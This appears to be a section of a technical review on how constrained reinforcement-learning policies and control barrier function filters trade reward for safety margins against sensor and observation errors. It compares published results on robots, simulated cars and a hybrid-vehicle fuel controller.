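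In HalfCheetah, however, SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-FDPI never broke the speed limit, to the precision reported, yet they earned more than FOCOPS, which broke it on about 34 steps per episode. If reward there mainly reflects speed, the robots with no violations must have run fast and steadily, perhaps only just below the limit. A budget of zero would then have left them with very little hazard distance, like the car that holds exactly 100 km/h.

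Yang, Teh and colleagues also compare three settings of one method, which resembles changing the budget. SAC-FDPI treats an action as safe if its estimate of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the next violation, is at most a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. If N were certain, these thresholds would require the next violation to be at least 53, 76 or 98 steps away. Tightening the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered the average reward over eight tasks by 9% and brought the already small cost close to zero.

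Reward fell by 18% on PointCircle, which suggests that the robot kept further from the boundary or moved more slowly. It fell by only 2% on HalfCheetah, so the robot can hardly have slowed down. This pattern is consistent with stricter limits making robots keep further from hazards in some tasks but not in others, though it only weakly supports that idea. On CarCircle, the middle threshold gave the lowest reward, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effect. No one measured how far these robots stayed from the hazards or tested them with disturbed observations.

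A direct test should apply the same random noise or constant bias to every policy's observations. When errors are instead chosen to maximise estimated future cost, a tight budget may make the estimates worse. The errors would then be weaker, and the policy would appear more robust than it is. The test should also compare violations per step, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* does, because a policy that crashes early has fewer steps in which to incur cost.

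## What a margin costs and how it can be obtained

A constrained policy can guard against observation errors by leaving part of its budget unused or by staying further from the hazard. Both reduce its reward, but similar reductions can provide very different amounts of protection.

### The price of unused budget

In the earlier example, a policy mixed cautious episodes (cost 2, reward 100) with tempting ones (cost 20, reward 160) and earned 110 under a budget of 5. If the budget falls to 4, the share of tempting episodes has to fall from 1/6 to 1/9, and the reward becomes

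8/9 × 100 + 1/9 × 160 ≈ 106.7.

Each unit of slack therefore reduces reward by about 3.3 units. This rate, λ = 60/18, is also the correct Lagrange multiplier, because it makes the penalty on the tempting policy's extra cost of 18 equal to its extra reward of 60.

The same relation holds near the optimum of other constrained problems, where cutting the budget by a small amount Δ lowers the best possible reward by about λΔ. An engineer who uses a Lagrangian method can therefore estimate λ from the training run by averaging the multiplier once it has settled. For large cuts, λΔ tends to underestimate the lost reward. Liu and colleagues show that the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a convex set once policies can be mixed, so each further unit of slack lowers the best possible reward by at least as much as the one before. Suppose the robot beside the painted line loses one unit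 of reward for each extra centimetre of distance. Slack then lowers its reward by about 1 unit per percentage point at a budget of 5%, and by about 30 units per percentage point at a budget of 0.1%.

In the mixture, the smaller budget makes tempting episodes rarer but doesn't change either policy. If a faulty sensor adds 12 to the cost of tempting episodes only, fragility falls from 2 to 1.3. But if the fault adds 6 to the cost of cautious episodes only, fragility rises from 5 to 5.3.

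The car with a speed limit of 20 m/s and a top speed of 30 m/s shows how little protection slack can provide. An episode has 200 one-second steps, and the faulty speedometer reads 0.3 m/s too low.

| | Best policy, budget of 5 | Best policy, budget of 0 | Budget of 5, but holding 19.7 m/s on lawful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 4,050 m | 4,000 m | 3,992 m |
| Cost with correct speedometer | 5 | 0 | 5 |
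| Cost with faulty speedometer | 200 | 200 | 5 |

The car loses 50 metres if it gives up the whole budget, and it remains as exposed to the fault as before. If it instead drives 0.3 m/s slower on the lawful steps, it loses 58 metres and the fault has no effect.

### How much distance an error requires

If a sensor's error never exceeds ε, a displayed distance of d̂ means that the true distance is at least d̂ − ε. The displayed margin must therefore be greater than ε to guarantee that the robot is outside the hazard, because at a reading of ε or less the robot may already have reached the edge.

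A robot that keeps its displayed distance just over ε stays farther from the hazard than it needs to unless the sensor overstates the distance by the full ε. If the sensor is accurate, the robot stays about ε away, and if the sensor understates the distance by ε, the robot stays about 2ε away.

A machine that cannot stop at once needs its margin before the last point at which it can still avoid the hazard. The earlier car, which needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, should brake when the display shows 42 metres if the display may be wrong by 2 metres. If the speedometer may also read 0.5 m/s too low, the car could be travelling at 20.5 m/s and need 42 metres to stop. It should then brake at 44 metres, since the speed error adds 2 metres, as much as the position error does.

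### Margins in control barrier functions

Control theory has a general version of this rule, built on functions like the h in the safety filter of Narava and colleagues, which falls to zero at the hazard boundary. Control theorists call such an h a control barrier function. The rate at which h changes is A(s) + B(s)u, where u is the command, A(s) is the change that would occur without a command, and B(s) is the effect of the command. An ordinary filter permits only commands that satisfy

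A(s) + B(s)u + αh(s) ≥ 0,

so h may fall quickly far from the hazard but only slowly near it.

With a wrong reading ŝ, the filter can calculate these terms only at ŝ. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, allow for the difference. Let K_A, K_h and K_B be the greatest rates at which A, αh and B change as the state changes. An error of size ε can then alter the three terms by at most K_A ε, K_h ε and K_B ε‖u‖. The true condition is certain to hold if

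A(ŝ) + B(ŝ)u + αh(ŝ) ≥ ε × (K_A + K_h + K_B‖u‖).

The right-hand side is the margin, and it goes to zero as the error does. The bound ε may vary with the measurement, so the margin can be larger in the dark for a camera that is less accurate there.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and controls its speed v directly, with h equal to its distance from the wall. Distance falls at the rate v wherever the robot is, so A is zero and B is constant. Only αh depends on position, with K_h = α, and the condition becomes

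v ≤ α(d̂ − ε).

With α = 0.5 per second and ε = 2 metres, a robot whose display shows 10 metres may drive at 4 m/s instead of 5. It must stop when the display shows 2 metres, as under the simple rule.

The term with ‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the robot's position. If an obstacle is almost dead ahead, steering left helps a robot that is slightly left of the obstacle's centre but harms one that is slightly right of it. A stronger command could do more harm, so it needs a larger margin. If the error is large enough, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that a system with an ordinary barrier function may have no measurement-robust one.

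Some other filters accept a command only if it is safe for every state compatible with the reading. A robot that doesn't know which side of an obstacle it is on may be unable to steer either way, which Rober and colleagues describe as overly conservative. Another type of filter adds a margin whose parameters don't depend on the size of the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that such a filter preserves the original safe region when errors are small. The proof treats a wrong reading's effect on the command as if it were a fault in the motors. Larger parameters strengthen the guarantee, but very large ones make the commands fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the state, so too large a margin can make a controller more sensitive to its readings.

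Rober and colleagues propose a compromise. Their first filter uses the worst case of A + αh over all the states compatible with the reading, but computes B directly from the reading. The true condition can then fail only because the command has a different effect at the true state than at the measured one, and the filter can check for this after choosing a command. In their second filter, a neural network sets the margin from the reading and the error bound. It is trained in simulated runs with a constant bias and penalised for entering or nearly entering the hazard, for altering the robot's original commands, and for large margins. The network thus learns to keep the robot away from the hazard mainly where a bias would cause trouble, though it has no formal guarantee.

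Both kinds of margin have worked on real machines. The second filter guided a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, through a field of obstacles despite position errors that made the robot collide when it used an ordinary filter. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) used a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera to test the kind of margin that Dean and colleagues introduced. These experiments support keeping extra distance from hazards as a remedy for observation errors, but they involve safety filters rather than policies trained under a cost budget.

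### Back-off with reinforcement learning

Errors that follow a bell curve can be any size, so they have no fixed bound. Process engineers instead choose an acceptable probability of violating the limit, then move the limit inwards by a margin, called a back-off, until the controller stays within that probability. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) applies this method to reinforcement learning. The policy trains against the tightened limits. The back-off should be the smallest one that meets the original limits with the required probability, because a larger one makes the policy too cautious and reduces its reward.

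*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) describes the back-off as the distance needed between the expected state and the constraint boundary, with a separate value for each constraint and each moment. For example, if the pressure limit is 10 bar and the true pressure varies around its target with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, staying under the limit with 99% probability at one moment requires a back-off of 0.23 bar. To stay under it at all 50 moments of a batch with the same probability, the engineer can allow a 0.02% risk at each moment, which requires a back-off of 0.35 bar.

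The back-off covers only the variation that occurs while the engineer sets it. If the simulated plant has perfect instruments, the back-off includes no allowance for instrument error.

A constrained policy could use the same method. If the real speed limit is 100 km/h, training can assign a cost to every step above 98 km/h. The best policy then uses its whole budget and drives at 98 km/h on the steps that incur no cost, so a speedometer that reads 2 km/h too low raises its speed on those steps only to 100 km/h. A search found no physical robot whose constrained policy was trained with a limit deliberately stricter than the real one. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* trained and scored its wheeled robot against the same speed limit.

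In simulation, Narava and colleagues compared their filter, which keeps a margin for errors in its predictions, with two Lagrangian methods and FOCOPS, all with a cost limit of zero. On three running robots with speed limits, the filtered policies broke the limit less often than the others and earned comparable rewards. One Lagrangian method earned more on two of the robots but broke the limit far more often.

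The margin's role in this result is less clear. The published formula subtracts the margin from every component of the predicted state. This is cautious when the component is a distance to a wall, but when it is a speed with an upper limit, subtracting the margin lowers the predicted speed and makes an action look safer than it is. The software may handle the sign correctly. The policies also received correct observations throughout, so the comparison does not directly test the effect of sensor errors.

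### What training on errors bought in 2022

Engineers can disturb the observations during training so that the policy learns a margin, instead of calculating one themselves. The requirement then becomes V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ for every error ν within the allowed size, so the policy's cost must stay within the budget under all of these errors. A policy can meet this requirement by keeping its cost well below the budget when observations are accurate, or by reacting less to changes in what it observes.

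Liu and colleagues tried several versions in their 2022 experiment. One trained on random noise. Another trained on cost-maximising errors, which the researchers recalculated as the policy changed. They enlarged these errors gradually, because strong errors at the start can prevent a policy from exploring. A third, smoothing, trained on correct readings but penalised the policy if a wrong reading would have changed its action probabilities. The tables give average results with a budget of 5 and ε = 0.05.

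Car-Run:

| Training | Reward, correct readings | Cost under random noise | Cost under cost-maximising error | Cost under reward-maximising error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 561 | 16.7 | 184 | 184 |
| Random noise | 557 | 1.0 | 184 | 184 |
| Smoothing, action-changing errors | 534 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| Smoothing, cost-maximising errors | 552 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Cost-maximising errors | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

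Car-Circle:

| Training | Reward, correct readings | Cost under random noise | Cost under cost-maximising error | Cost under reward-maximising error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 447 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89 |
| Random noise | 430 | 2.1 | 71 | 95 |
| Smoothing, action-changing errors | 436 | 5.1 | 126 | 94 |
| Smoothing, cost-maximising errors | 439 | 0.1 | 91 | 88 |
| Cost-maximising errors | 270 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

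As on Car-Run, noise training on Car-Circle protected against random noise with little loss of reward, but did not protect against deliberately chosen errors. Reward fell by 4%, and the cost under the action-changing error rose from 4.9 to 103.5.

Training on cost-maximising errors reduced the reward on Car-Run by 10%. Under the cost-maximising error, the reward of the cars trained this way rose by 47, compared with 64 for ordinary cars. They still sped up considerably, but they started slowly enough that their reward reached only 553, below the 561 that ordinary cars earned with almost no violations. This suggests that most of their protection came from hazard distance.

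The cars smoothed against cost-maximising errors achieved nearly the same safety while giving up less than 2% of the reward. The error raised their reward by only 16, from 552 to 568, so they drove close to the limit but hardly reacted to the false readings. On this task, reacting less to errors sacrificed much less reward than staying further from the limit.

Smoothing did not work on Car-Circle. It more than doubled the cost under the cost-maximising error, although some of that increase may be misleading because this error was unusually weak against the ordinary cars. Under the reward-maximising error, it made almost no difference. Smoothing may have failed here because a car has to react to its position to turn back at the edge of the safe region, whereas holding a steady speed requires little reaction.

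Smoothing also made training fail outright in some of the other tasks, particularly with reward-maximising errors. Liu and colleagues explain that these errors make an ordinary state look like a highly rewarding one. The penalty then trains the policy to treat highly rewarding states as ordinary, so it stops seeking them out.

The price of training on cost-maximising errors varied widely across the six tasks:

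| Task | Reward lost with correct readings | Cost under cost-maximising error, before and after | Cost under reward-maximising error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 10% | 184 → 0.0 | 184 → 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 24% | 79 → 3.0 | 79 → 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 12% | 66 → 2.2 | 121 → 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 40% | 39 → 1.4 | 89 → 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 56% | 24 → 0.9 | 20 → 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 35% | 67 → 1.9 | 81 → 9.0 |

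After this training, every average cost was within the budget under the kind of error used in training, but five of the six were still over it under the reward-maximising error. This is possible because the cost-maximising errors only approximate the worst case.

The reward given up for a margin also depends on the policy used for comparison. On Car-Circle, FOCOPS trained on reward-maximising errors earned a reward of 306, slightly more than the 304 of ordinary FOCOPS, and its cost under those errors was 0.8 instead of 49. But ordinary FOCOPS already earned 32% less reward than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on this task.

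### The same defences against larger errors

Liu and colleagues released their defended policies, and *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* tested one of each kind with errors built from recordings. The table gives average costs at ε = 0.10.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Reward-maximising errors | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
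| Cost-maximising errors | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Smoothing, action-changing errors | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing, cost-maximising errors | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Training on errors, which had worked best in 2022, now gave little protection on CarCircle and made matters worse on DroneRun. A likely reason is the size of the errors. Liu and colleagues reported training with ε = 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones, so these errors were twice as large as those in training for cars and four times as large for drones. A car that keeps just enough distance to stay safe with an error of 0.05 may not be safe with an error of 0.10.

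Smoothing lowered the cost in every task, but on DroneRun it also reduced the reward with correct readings from 1,137 to 553. The cost of 0.8 on CarCircle should be treated with caution, because in 2022 policies trained in the same way had a cost of 91 under cost-maximising errors half as large. Those policies had almost no cost under action-changing errors, so they seem to resist only some kinds of error. The newer test also used only one policy for each entry, so the CarCircle result might come from an unusually good one.

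The same study tested a defence that adds noise or random behaviour to the recordings the adversary learns from, leaving the policy and its margin unchanged. This usually reduced the harm on DroneCircle, but in some DroneRun tests it multiplied the harm by up to 25.

### The price in fuel

The reward in these simulations has no obvious practical value, but in a study of hybrid cars it measures fuel consumption. In *Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV*, Yan and Sun (2024) trained policies to choose the engine power of a simulated Toyota hybrid over a standard test drive of about 11 km. The policy observes the car's speed and the battery's charge, which a real car can only estimate. The cost is how far the charge goes outside a permitted range. Yan and Sun used the training methods from the 2022 experiment with ε = 0.015 and trained four policies with each.

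| Training | Fuel, correct readings | Cost, correct readings | Cost under random noise | Cost under reward-maximising error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 334 g | 3.8 | 3.9 | 10.3 |
| Random noise | 345 g | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Cost-maximising errors | 342 g | 2.7 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reward-maximising errors | 341 g | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Smoothing, action-changing errors | 324 g | 30.1 | 29.6 | 43.8 |
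| Smoothing, cost-maximising errors | 316 g | 23.8 | 23.5 | 35.3 |

Policies trained on observation errors used 2% to 3% more fuel than ordinary policies. With reward-maximising errors, this training reduced fragility from 6.5 to 1.9. The extra fuel also lowered the cost when readings were correct, so part of it went towards slack under the budget. The averages for the ordinary policies are uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6.1 under the reward-maximising error.

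The smoothed policies saved fuel by letting the battery stray much further outside its range, even with correct readings. A third smoothing method, which used reward-maximising errors, failed to learn the task reliably. Yan and Sun conclude that every method except the third solved the problem, but this is hard to accept for the other two smoothing methods, whose policies had six to eight times the cost of the ordinary ones.

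Chosen errors did much less damage here than in the speed-limit tasks, partly because cost here grows with the size of the deviation instead of jumping at a threshold. Random noise made almost no difference to any of the policies, perhaps because the battery's charge reflects many past decisions, whose errors largely cancel. A manufacturer worried only about random noise of this size would therefore get almost no extra protection for the additional fuel.
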